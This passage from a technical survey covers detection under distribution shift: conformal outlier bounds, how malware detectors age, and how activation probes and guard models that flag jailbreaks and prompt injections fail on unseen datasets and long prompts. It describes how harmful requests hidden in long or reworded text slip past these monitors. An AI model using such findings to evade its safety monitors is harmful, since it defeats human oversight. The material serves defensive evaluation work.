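Calibration data may also contain unnoticed outliers. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) found that this usually leads to more misses rather than more false alarms. Suppose 20 of the 999 calibration inputs are outliers that score above all the normal ones. A new outlier of the same kind must score among the top 10 of the 21 outliers to raise an alarm, so the detector catches only 48% of them. Deleting the highest-scoring calibration inputs is risky because, if the set was clean, deleting the top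 ten and recalibrating nearly doubles the false-alarm rate, to 1.9%.

### When normal data change

Exchangeability fails if normal data in use come from a different distribution P′. For a given calibration set, the detector flags a fixed region, and the probability of that region changes by at most TV(P,P′). The false-alarm rate is therefore at most

$$\alpha + \mathrm{TV}(P,P')$$

on average. Barber and Tibshirani prove a more general form of this bound.

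The bound is often too loose to be useful. In the first section's example, where the noise had a standard deviation of 1.3 instead of 1, the distance is about 0.126. For a target of 1%, the bound is 13.6%, while the actual rate is 3.7%. For a target of 1 in 100,000, the bound is still above 12%, while the actual rate is about 0.05%. Designers can rarely calculate the distance anyway. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) describes estimating it as impractical without the densities, and instead uses unlabelled data from the new source to estimate the loss of reliability.

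If the designer knows how the mix of normal inputs has changed, reweighting can restore the guarantee. Suppose 90% of the calibration photographs were taken in daytime and 10% at night, and the threshold flags 0.5% of the daytime photographs and 5.5% of the night ones, or 1% overall. If half of the photographs in use are night ones, the false alarm rate rises to 3%. Counting each night photograph 5 times and each daytime one 0.56 times makes the calibration set match the new mix, and the threshold rises until the rate is 1% again. In general, the weight is the density of an input in use divided by its density during calibration.

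*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) describes software for this method. In a test that aimed to keep false alarms to 10% of all alarms, reweighting restored control after a covariate shift. The method requires that every kind of normal input in use could also have occurred in the calibration data. If the calibration set contains no night photographs, reweighting cannot correct for their absence. If 10 of its 1,000 photographs were taken at night, those 10 supply half the total weight, which makes the threshold unreliable.

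Reweighted p-values can also lose the form of dependence that the Benjamini-Hochberg guarantee relies on. *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (2026) refers to a modified selection procedure by Jin and Candès for this case.

For slow drift of an unknown kind, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give recent data more weight. Their weights wᵢ, between 0 and 1, are fixed in advance. For a detector, the result is

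$$F \le \alpha + \frac{\sum_i w_i\,d_i}{1+\sum_i w_i}$$

where dᵢ is the total variation distance between the whole sequence of data and the same sequence with the new input and calibration input i swapped. Old data that differ greatly from the present thus do little harm if their weights are small. Unlike reweighting with estimated densities, this method keeps its exact guarantee if nothing has changed. It gives up resolution in return. If each weight is 1% smaller than the next more recent one, the weights sum to less than 99, so no p-value can fall below 1%.

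*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that learns the weights while the detector is running. A pretrained model forecasts a signal, such as a machine's sensor readings, and the score is the forecast error. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the p-values are spread as evenly as possible between 0 and 1, as they should be for normal data. It can learn, for example, to compare a reading with earlier ones from the same point in a repeating cycle. The method performed well on synthetic and real data, but the bound by Barber and colleagues covers only weights fixed in advance. A lasting fault could also enter the reference data and gradually come to look normal.

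For data that can change arbitrarily, Barber and Tibshirani point to online methods that began with work by Gibbs and Candès. In a simple version with a 1% target, each false alarm raises the threshold by 99 small steps, and each normal input that passes lowers it by one. If the threshold stays within limits, the rises and falls must balance over time, so the long-run false-alarm rate must be 1%. The rate may still be much higher for a while, and somebody has to establish which inputs were normal.

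### Bounding misses with contaminated data

None of these methods limits how many outliers are missed, because normal data contain no information about the outliers. Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues get that information from unlabelled data that already contain outliers (*Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, 2018). Their example is a survey of insects in freshwater samples, where some specimens belong to species missing from the classifier's training data.

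The method compares a clean sample with a mixed one. Suppose 10% of the mixed inputs are outliers, and a threshold flags 10% of the clean sample and 18% of the mixed sample. Of 1,000 mixed inputs, 900 are normal, and about 90 of these should be above the threshold. As 180 are above it, the other 90 must be outliers. The mixed sample contains 100 outliers, so the threshold catches about 90% of them, although nobody knows which inputs they are. In general, if F₀(t) and Fₘ(t) are the shares of clean and mixed inputs with scores up to t, the miss rate at threshold t is

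$$M(t) = \frac{F_m(t) - (1-\pi)F_0(t)}{\pi}$$

The algorithm chooses the highest threshold whose estimated miss rate is at most a target q. Its guarantee requires the following:

1. The clean sample contains only normal inputs, and the normal inputs in the mixed sample come from the same distribution. All inputs are independent draws, and their scores are continuous.
2. The designer knows π, the share of outliers in the mixed sample, or an upper limit on it. With only an upper limit, normal inputs must also be at least as likely as mixed inputs to score below any given threshold.
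3. Future outliers come from the same distribution as those in the mixed sample. Their share may change.
4. Both samples have more than n inputs, where

$$n = \frac{1}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\sqrt{1-\delta}}\right)\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{2-\pi}{\pi}\right)^2$$

The miss rate is then at most q + ε with probability at least 1 − δ. If q, ε and δ are all 5% and a tenth of the mixed inputs are outliers, this guarantee requires about 315,000 inputs in each sample. If only 1% are outliers, it requires about 35 million.

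Liu and colleagues found that much smaller samples are often enough. In simulations with 10,000 inputs per sample, 10% outliers and a target of catching 98% of them, the method caught 97.5% on average. Its false-alarm rate was 8.8%, compared with 3.7% for the ideal threshold. With 100 inputs and 1% outliers, so that the mixed sample contained about one outlier, it caught only 71%.

Setting the upper limit on the share of outliers too high causes more false alarms. In the example with 1,000 mixed inputs, a designer who allowed for 15% outliers would expect 85 normal inputs above the threshold and conclude that the threshold caught only 95 of 150 outliers. The algorithm would then lower a threshold that was already good enough. On six real datasets, overstating the share by up to one percentage point raised the detection rate by 1 to 5 points but the false-alarm rate by 1 to 34 points. Liu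 and colleagues had no method for finding an upper limit from the data that was guaranteed to be valid.

Experts can also label some inputs during use. *ASAT* (2025) uses these labels to update both the score and the threshold, and guarantees a limit on how many outliers the detector accepts throughout its deployment. This guarantee, too, assumes that the distribution of outliers stays the same. The paper suggests monitoring for changes and restarting after each one, which leaves the detector without a guarantee until it has new labels. Liu and colleagues say their guarantee does not apply in adversarial settings, where attackers can change their methods in response to the detector and the outliers may therefore have no fixed distribution.

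## Malware detectors as new families appear

Malware keeps changing because malware writers profit from programs unlike those that antivirus companies already know. A detector left unchanged therefore gets worse over time. For years, the usual tests hid most of this decline.

### How a random split uses the future

A learned malware detector is usually an ordinary two-class classifier. Its designers collect malicious and harmless files, turn each into a list of features and fit a model that separates the two groups. Drebin, a detector for Android apps, records whether an app contains particular components, such as a permission or a web address, and fits a linear classifier to these yes-or-no features.

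The labels usually come from VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, counted an app as malicious if at least four products flagged it and as harmless if none did. They left out the apps in between, about 13% of the collection they used.

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. Researchers often tested detectors on a random sample of files held back from training. This puts variants of almost every family into the training data, including families that first appeared near the end of the collection period. A detector in use has not been trained on families that appear later, so the random split overstates how well it works.

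### The TESSERACT rules

Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules for a fair test:

1. Every training file is older than every test file.
2. In each test period, the malicious and harmless files come from the same span of time. Otherwise a classifier can score well by telling old apps from new ones, for example by the Android functions they use.
3. The share of malware in the test data matches the share in real use. For Android, they settled on 10%, after finding estimates between 6% and 18.8%.

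The third rule matters because most papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are true) and recall (the share of malware caught). A detector that catches 95% of malware at a 5% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.97 if nine in ten test files are malicious, but 0.79 if one in ten is.

To summarise a detector's decline in one number, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate its F1 separately for each of N months and take the area under the resulting curve:

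$$\mathrm{AUT} = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\frac{f_k+f_{k+1}}{2}$$

where $f_k$ is the score in month k. This area under time is simply the average monthly score, with the first and last months counting half.

They retested Drebin and MaMaDroid on 129,728 apps from 2014 to 2016. MaMaDroid models the order in which an app calls Android functions. The table gives F1 scores when 10% of the apps in both the training and test data are malware.

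| Test | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Random split | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Training on later apps, testing on earlier ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The MaMaDroid paper had reported scores of up to 0.99 on a random split in which 86% of the apps were malicious. A third detector, a neural network using Drebin's features, had the best area under time of the three, 0.64, although it had scored about the same as Drebin on a random split.

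The errors in the fair test were mostly misses. Over two years, Drebin missed about half of the malicious apps (3,851) and raised false alarms on about 1.5% of the harmless ones (965). MaMaDroid missed about four in five malicious apps. Increasing the share of malware in Drebin's training data from 10% to 50% cut its misses to 1,793 but increased its false alarms to 3,728, much as lowering the threshold for flagging an app would.

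### Uncertain dates and unlike datasets

Splitting files by time requires knowing when each one appeared. Pendlebury and colleagues used a date stored in each app's code. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) consider this date unreliable because anyone can change it and Android's development tools have removed it by default since 2016.

The compilation date in Windows programs has similar problems. Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, found that it often disagreed with the date VirusTotal first received the file, at about the same rate for harmless and malicious programs. They also trained models to estimate the date of first appearance from a file's contents, but the errors spanned a substantial part of the collection period. VirusTotal's dates are not always a good substitute. In one Windows dataset that *EXE-Bench* (2026) examined, 45% of the files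 had a first submission date later than their stated collection date.

A detector can also use dates to tell malicious programs from harmless ones. In *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026) took malicious and harmless Windows programs from different collections. In a pilot test, the compilation year alone separated the two with an AUROC of 0.83, so they removed dates from the detector's input. They also kept only one file from each group with identical code, which removed 79.8% of one malware collection.

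With these precautions, the detector caught 93.47% of later malware. Its threshold was set for 1% false alarms, but the actual rate was 1.45%, possibly because the harmless test files belonged to programs absent from the training and validation data.

Following all three TESSERACT rules still does not make results comparable. Chow and colleagues tested five detectors on two Android datasets that follow the rules and cover the same years, 2014 to 2018. All five scored consistently higher on one dataset than on the other. Labelling an app malicious required flags from 15 antivirus products in the easier dataset and from four in the harder one. Malware that many products recognise is probably easier to detect. In the harder dataset, new families also steadily replaced old ones, a trend missing from the easier one.

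### EMBER2024 and the files that antivirus products missed

*EMBER2024* (2025) is among the largest recent tests. Its dataset has 3.2 million files in six formats: 32-bit Windows, 64-bit Windows and .NET programs, Android apps, Linux programs and PDFs. The training files cover 52 weeks from September 2023, and the test files come from the next 12 weeks. Half of the test files are malicious.

EMBER2024 also includes a "challenge set" of 6,315 files that no antivirus product on VirusTotal flagged at first, but that enough products flagged more than 30 days later to count as malicious. This set is separate from the training and test data. CrowdStrike, a security company that contributed to the dataset, explains in its post *EMBER2024* (2025) that the first EMBER benchmark had become too easy, with its own baseline model reaching an AUROC above 0.999.

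The baseline for the new dataset is LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees. The table shows how well it separated each of three groups of malware from the same 303,000 harmless files.

| Malware | Malicious files | AUROC | Area under precision-recall curve | Caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test set | 303,000 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 94% |
| Families absent from training | 2,709 | not reported | 0.899 | not reported |
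| Challenge set | 6,315 | 0.954 | 0.572 | about half (estimate) |

*EMBER2024* gives a detection rate at 1% false alarms only for the ordinary test set, so the last entry is an estimate from the AUROC. The estimate assumes that scores for malicious and harmless files are Gaussian with equal spread. For the ordinary test set, this assumption gives 94%, which agrees with the measured rate. For the challenge set, it gives 52% and an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.54, close to the measured area of 0.57.

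The paper concludes that performance clearly degrades on new families, but its figures are weak evidence for this. Precision falls when malware is rarer, and malware makes up half the files in the ordinary test but less than 1% in the test on new families. Under the same Gaussian assumption, ordinary malware would score about 0.89 at that lower proportion, almost the same as the new families. Rarity does not explain the low score on the challenge set, where malware is more common than in the test on new families.

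Raff and Kapoor found that only 605 of the 4,868 Windows challenge files first appeared after the training period. Most date from the same weeks as the training data, so age is not the main reason the challenge files are hard to detect.

Average detection rates can also hide large differences between families. *Phantomware* (2026) trained a neural network on about 44,500 malicious files, including only five from one chosen family, then tested it on that family's ten newest files. Across 57 such experiments, the network missed 10.5% of the new files. It detected all ten files for 34 families and missed one to nine for each of the others.

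### Withholding a verdict

A detector that meets an unfamiliar file could leave the decision to an analyst. Transcend, a framework from 2017, does this by checking how well a file fits the class that the classifier assigns to it. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending Transcend*, developed a faster successor called Transcendent. Its simplest version works as follows:

1. Train the classifier on part of the labelled files and keep the rest for calibration.
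2. Give each calibration file a score for how poorly it fits its class. With Drebin, a file close to the boundary between the classes fits poorly.
3. When a new file arrives, let the classifier choose a class. Then calculate the file's conformal p-value, here the share of calibration files in that class that fit as poorly or worse.
4. Withhold the verdict if the p-value is below the threshold for that class.

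Suppose the classifier calls an app harmless, but only 8 of 1,000 harmless calibration apps are at least as close to the decision boundary. The app's p-value is 0.008, so with a threshold of 0.05 it goes to an analyst. Because malware changes, the p-values no longer guarantee an error rate, so Transcendent uses them only as a sign that a file differs from earlier ones.

Barbero and colleagues trained Drebin on apps from 2014 and tested it on apps from the next four years. They rejected apps using thresholds on p-values, chosen to give the best F1 on accepted calibration apps while rejecting less than 15% of all calibration apps. Without rejection, the area under time was between 0.44 and 0.48, depending on how they divided the data for calibration. On accepted apps, it was between 0.76 and 0.95. Thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities gave 0.39 to 0.53.

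The share of apps withheld started near 15% and rose over the years. On average, about 26 apps a day were withheld, or nearly a fifth of the apps if they had arrived evenly. In two of the three versions, the F1 on withheld apps was zero, which means the classifier would have caught none of the withheld malware. Barbero and colleagues take the score to mean that it would have misclassified all the withheld apps, but that is too strong for the harmless ones, because F1 ignores those that a classifier correctly accepts.

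A separate test used one month of data for training and the next 59 for testing. Rejection cut errors among accepted apps from 23,015 to 2,187 with the most thorough threshold search, and to 3,259 with a faster one. One kind of error, labeled false negatives in the paper, fell from 19,486 to zero. But the paper's recall of 0.92 is possible only if harmless apps are the positive class, since the whole dataset contains just 26,387 malicious apps. It is therefore unclear whether these errors were missed malware or false alarms.

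The original test of Transcend made drift too easy to detect. It combined two separate Android datasets, and Barbero and colleagues found that the malware differed far more between the training and test data than it does when apps change naturally.

Rejecting uncertain inputs can also lower a detector's score on the inputs that remain. When Pendlebury and colleagues withheld low-probability verdicts, Drebin's area under time rose from 0.58 to 0.72, but 10,283 apps, about one in seven, received no verdict. MaMaDroid withheld verdicts on 3,595 apps, and its area under time on the rest fell from 0.32 to 0.28.

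Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro (2025), in *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks*, tested rejection on Android apps from 2021 to 2024. For most of the classifiers, withholding the least certain verdicts lowered the F1 on accepted apps, though all four versions of Transcendent improved. F1 can fall this way when a detector's confidence is lowest on malware it classifies correctly.

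They also tested CADE, which flags apps far from the centres of the known classes, much as the Mahalanobis score does for images. Its errors were concentrated among apps close to a centre, where it was confident. New malware that resembles known apps is therefore a problem for this method, just as dogs were for a network trained on cats.

### Recent drift benchmarks and the cost of labels

Two newer benchmarks cover longer periods of Android malware. *LAMDA* (2025) contains more than a million apps from 1,380 families, collected from 2013 to 2025, except 2015. *McNdroid* (2026) has 858,859 samples from 1,354 families and includes several kinds of data about each app.

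*Moirae* (2026) tested detectors trained on apps from 2011 to 2016. The accuracy of one, CL-Malware, fell from 92.46% on apps from 2017 to 61.50% on apps from 2021. The paper's own system runs each app and judges its behaviour without training on labelled examples. Its accuracy stayed between about 87% and 92%, but its recall fell to about 77% in 2021 because some malicious behaviour did not occur during the run. The comparison may favour the paper's system, since any pretrained models it relies on could have learned from material published after 2021, which would break the first TESSERACT rule.

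The usual remedy for ageing is to retrain the detector on new files, which someone has to label first. Active learning reduces this work by choosing for labelling only the files the detector is least certain about. The table shows how monthly retraining affected the area under time in the tests by Pendlebury and colleagues.

| Share of new apps labelled | Labels over two years | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
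|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 1% | 709 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| All | 71,988 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

The first 1% of labels, about one a day, gave Drebin more than half of its possible improvement. Labelling everything would take about 100 labels a day, and the paper cites an estimate that an average company can manage 80. Real volumes are much larger. The antivirus company Kaspersky, cited by Herzog and colleagues, found 815,735 new malicious Android installation packages in 2025, over 2,200 a day.

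Their own tests allowed 50 to 400 labels a month, but every method's performance still declined over the 30 test months, whatever the number of labels. On older datasets, the same kinds of detector declined only slightly or not at all, so how quickly a detector ages depends heavily on the data.

An option that takes less work is to retrain the detector on its own predictions, as *ADAPT* (2025) does for Android, Windows and PDF malware. Mistakes can then reinforce themselves. Barbero and colleagues saw this in DroidEvolver, an earlier detector that updates itself this way. Its performance was steady for most of a two-year test, then deteriorated in the last four months as its predicted labels got worse.

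A related problem is that antivirus verdicts on a new file can take about a year to settle. A designer who retrains a detector every month and treats unflagged files as harmless would mislabel malware like the files in EMBER2024's challenge set as harmless in the training data.

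## Classifiers for malicious prompts tested on unseen datasets

Malware researchers found how quickly their detectors lose accuracy by testing them on files newer than the training data. Classifiers for malicious prompts, the texts people use to try to misuse a language model, need to be tested on prompts from new sources instead. Their designers combine many public datasets, each with its own source and style, so a random split puts prompts from every dataset into both the training and the test data. Testing on a dataset that was left out of training entirely shows how a classifier handles a new source. In this test, classifiers with nearly perfect scores on a random split miss many attacks, and some also flag many harmless prompts.

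Malicious prompts include plain requests for harmful help, jailbreaks meant to bypass a model's safety training, and prompt injections meant to replace the user's instructions with an attacker's. An injection is indirect if it appears in material the model has to process, such as an email or the output of a software tool.

### How a probe works

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, each list has 4,096 numbers. A token's activations also depend on the tokens before it, so those of the last token can contain information about the whole prompt.

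A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. The simplest kind computes

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

where h is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of weights and b is a constant. The designer runs labelled prompts through the language model, records h for each, and adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for malicious prompts and close to 0 for harmless ones. The language model itself stays the same. In use, the probe flags a prompt if p is above a threshold, often 0.5.

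A probe reads activations that the model already computes, so it takes little extra compute to run. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their probes use less than a ten-thousandth of the compute needed to have a large language model judge each prompt. But a probe learns from examples of what to reject, so it can have the same weakness as the detectors trained on one narrow kind of anomaly.

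### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, collected 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious, from 18 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation splits the prompts randomly into five parts, trains a probe on four and tests it on the fifth. Leave-one-dataset-out testing instead trains a probe on all datasets but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Fomin merged two datasets that shared a format, which left 17 tests. The table gives AUROCs for probes on four language models.

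| Language model | Cross-validation | Unseen datasets | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

False alarms and misses both increased when the test dataset was left out of training. With the threshold at 0.5, the Llama probe raised false alarms on 0.8% of new emails from the company Enron when its training data included other Enron emails, and on 17.4% when it did not. On Mosscap, a collection of attempts to make a model reveal a password, the miss rate rose from 0.5% to 20.6%.

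The results also varied greatly between datasets that look alike. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain plain harmful requests, but the Llama probe missed 9% of one and 57% of the other. Results on the same dataset also differed between language models. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the tool-based injections in the InjecAgent dataset, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B caught none.

The AUROCs for unseen datasets combine scores from 17 separately trained probes. If the probe that scored HarmBench generally gave lower scores than the one that scored the Enron emails, the combined AUROC would fall even if each probe ranked its own prompts well. This probably explains part of the gap, since the best threshold ranged from 0.01 for some datasets to 0.73 for another. The same variation is a problem for a designer who has to set one threshold in advance.

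A larger test shows that probes also get worse at ranking malicious prompts above harmless ones within an unseen dataset. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) tested five kinds of probe on Llama-3.1-8B, leaving each of 29 datasets out of training in turn. On the seven datasets with both malicious and harmless prompts, the average AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the probe, compared with 0.998 in cross-validation. Even with a new threshold for each dataset, set to give 1% false alarms, the simplest probe caught 38.9% of attacks, down from 97.4% in cross-validation.

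With a fixed threshold, all five kinds of probe flagged more than 97% of one dataset of harmless conversations about using software tools. David and colleagues also found that ordinary typos lowered detection, most for probes that read a single token.

### Recognising the dataset instead of the attack

Six of Fomin's 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones. In these datasets, any feature that identifies the dataset also identifies the correct label. Suppose the training data consist of 10,000 harmless office emails and 10,000 attempts to extract a password. The rule "anything laid out like an email is harmless" makes no mistakes on the training data or on a random test split, but it labels malicious emails as harmless.

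Prompts are easy to trace to their datasets. All the Mosscap prompts, for instance, have the same opening instructions and secret password. Fomin trained a classifier on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time, compared with under 6% for random guessing.

To find out how far the probes relied on such cues, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero for any one prompt. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept. A probe on these features gives feature j the weight $w_j$ when all datasets are in the training data, and the weight $w_j^{(-i)}$ when dataset i is missing. The feature's retention is

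$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

A feature whose weight is normally 2.0 but drops to 0.3 without one particular dataset has a retention of 0.15. Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. By this definition, shortcuts made up 28% of the 50 features with the largest weights on Llama-3.1-8B and 44% on Gemma-3-27B. For Llama, the share is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with a cut-off of 0.7.

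Low retention doesn't prove that a feature has nothing to do with attacks. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts came from Mosscap, almost the only dataset with attempts to extract a password, so a feature that really detected such attempts would also lose its weight without Mosscap. When Fomin removed all 14 shortcuts, the average AUROC on unseen datasets changed by only 0.1 points, because other features held much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap.

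On five datasets with a more even mix of malicious and harmless prompts, the gap between cross-validation and leave-one-dataset-out testing still averaged 12.5 points, so datasets with only one kind of prompt cannot explain the whole gap. The malicious and harmless prompts within a dataset can also differ in ways peculiar to that dataset, for example because different people wrote them.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) give more direct evidence of superficial cues in *False Sense of Security*. They trained probes on language models of up to 72 billion parameters, using one harmless and one malicious dataset. The probes were over 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets, but they caught between 0% and 43% of prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, which were not in the training data. They also flagged 5% to 21% of prompts from an unseen harmless dataset. Probes on larger models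 did no better. These results may be so much worse than Fomin's because training on two datasets is a harsher test.

A simple classifier that only counts words and short phrases usually reached over 95% accuracy on the same random splits, so a high score on them is not evidence that a probe detects harmful meaning. Wang and colleagues then had a language model replace the harmful part of each malicious prompt but keep the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts. After the language model reworded the harmless prompts, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%. The probes had evidently learned the typical phrasing of the malicious datasets.

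The classifiers had also learned to associate certain words with malicious prompts. They wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of prompts in a set of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as how to "kill" a Python process.

### Attempts to close the gap

Fomin tried seven standard remedies, but none came close to eliminating the gap. The changes below are in average accuracy on unseen datasets.

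| Remedy | Change in points |
|---|---|
| Training against a second classifier that tries to name the dataset | +0.4, but unstable |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Giving small datasets more weight (two versions) | −1.0 and −0.5 |
| Giving each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and harmless prompts | −0.1 to 0 |
| Removing the shortcut features (Gemma-3-27B) | +0.7 |

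The second remedy, removing the 16 directions that identify datasets, raised accuracy by 21 points on one dataset of malicious emails but lowered it by 34 points on InjecAgent. Removing 16 random directions hardly changed accuracy. Some of the directions that identify datasets therefore also help to detect attacks, possibly because datasets differ partly in the kind of attack they contain.

More training data can help. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found that a probe for detecting indirect injections had a smaller gap between its results on training data and held-out data as the training set grew. The kind of data also matters. When Fomin left out both AdvBench and HarmBench, which left no dataset of plain harmful requests in the training data, accuracy on the two fell from 71% to 45%.

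Another partial remedy, from David and Fomin's *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026), is to add a short instruction after the user's message that asks the language model to classify that message. The probe reads the activations at the end of the instruction, and the system then discards the instruction so that it doesn't affect the model's answer to the user. On datasets absent from training, this raised the average AUROC by up to about 4 points. It helped in 22 of 27 combinations of language model and dataset, mostly where the probe had been weak.

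Asking the model to sort messages into meaningless classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as asking for "malicious" and "benign", except at very low false-alarm rates, where the real names helped. Part of the gain comes from adding any text at all after the message. David and Fomin do not present the method as a way to close the gap.

A designer can also use a guard model, a language model trained to judge text directly, but these also miss some kinds of attack. Meta's Llama Guard caught 97% of plain harmful requests in Fomin's collection but only 27% of indirect injections, with false alarms on 3.0% of harmless prompts. At the same false-alarm rate, the Llama probe caught 64% of the harmful requests and 60% of the indirect injections on unseen datasets. One specialised injection detector flagged nearly every attack but also 82% of harmless prompts. Another flagged only 4% of harmless prompts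 but missed 92% of indirect injections.

### Prompts longer than those in training

Google DeepMind uses probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár and colleagues trained their probes on harmless and malicious examples of both short prompts and multi-turn conversations. The harmless examples included legitimate questions about computer security. Long prompts and two sets of disguised attacks appeared only in the test. The long prompts each contained a request and a large amount of code, and the harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

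These probes compute a score for every token and then combine the scores. An example with invented numbers shows why the way of combining them matters. Suppose 50 tokens of a malicious request score +4 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt if the average is above 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is

$$\frac{50\times 4 - 50\times 1}{100} = 1.5$$

so the probe flags it. In a prompt of 100,000 tokens, the same request gives an average of −0.9975, practically the same as the −1 of a harmless prompt. The probe misses the request in any prompt of 250 tokens or more.

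Lowering the threshold to −0.999 would work only if harmless prompts always averaged exactly −1, but the average also varies with the subject and style of the text. Radio receivers have the same problem when the noise level is uncertain.

An attention probe replaces the plain average with a weighted one and learns which tokens to weight more heavily, but the same problem returns in long enough prompts. If each malicious token gets 150 times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 malicious tokens have over 99% of the weight in the short prompt but only about 7% in the long one, and the long prompt's score is about −0.65.

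Taking the highest token score instead gives +4 at any length. The cost is more false alarms, because every additional token is another chance of an unusually high score. If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the false-alarm rate is 0.01% for 100 tokens but

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{100{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

for 100,000. At 900,000 tokens it is about 59%. Neighbouring tokens in a real text are not independent, so the increase should be slower, but it goes in the same direction.

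A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average. With windows of ten tokens, a window inside the malicious request still averages +4. If one harmless token scores +4 by chance and the other nine in its window score −1, that window averages −0.5. Kramár and colleagues chose a probe of this kind, with attention weights inside each window, for their further experiments.

The table shows how these designs performed in the test. The "maximum" probes have several heads. Each head scores the tokens with its own weights, and the probe adds up the highest score from each head.

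| Detector | False alarms, short ordinary prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 1.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Attention | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Maximum | 0.3% | 7.8% | 15.3% | 0.4% |
| Maximum, 20 heads | 1.1% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest window average (selected) | 0.7% | 1.2% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
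| Design found by automated search | 0.1% | 1.7% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Attention, long prompts in training | 0.6% | 1.2% | 9.4% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The probes' results on short prompts barely indicated how they would fail on long ones. Kramár and colleagues set every threshold using only short prompts. The attention probe and the 20-head maximum probe missed about the same share of short attacks, but on long prompts one missed nearly nine in ten attacks and the other flagged more than four in five harmless prompts.

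The automated search used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. It tried about 2,500 designs and independently produced one that takes a maximum. The comparison is slightly biased toward this design because the search used some long prompts to score the candidates. The differences between the best new designs were too small to rank them.

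Including long prompts in the training data also solved the problem without changing the attention probe's design. But it made training 22 times as expensive, because the activations for those prompts did not fit in the processors' memory.

The new designs helped less with the other shifts. The selected probe missed 26% of attacks that developed over several turns, although its training data included a few. It also missed 2% of one set of disguised attacks and 42% of the other. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% of the multi-turn attacks and 9% and 21% of the two disguised sets, but it flagged 14% of short harmless questions about computer security, twice as many as the probe. Kramár and colleagues also say that their methods do little against people who study a filter and adapt their prompts to it.

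Guard models that read the text directly also have trouble with long prompts. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short harmful texts among harmless Wikipedia passages and tested 15 guard models, counting each strictness setting as a separate model. As the prompts grew from about 250 to 32,000 words, the share of harmful texts the models caught fell by 50 percentage points on average. Their accuracy on harmless texts fell by only about one point, so nearly all the additional errors were misses.

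Chen and colleagues separated the effects of dilution and length by filling the same space with copies of the harmful text. Detection then fell by only 18 points, from 85% to 68%, so most of the loss came from the harmless text around the harmful part. In six models they examined more closely, the share of attention on the harmful text fell to between a third and a fifth of its original level.

Their simplest remedy is to split a long text into chunks and judge each one separately. This restores much of the lost detection but, like taking a maximum, produces more false alarms as the text gets longer. If a guard model wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks, independently of one another, it will wrongly flag 72% of harmless texts that are 128 chunks long.

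### Sending uncertain cases to a larger model

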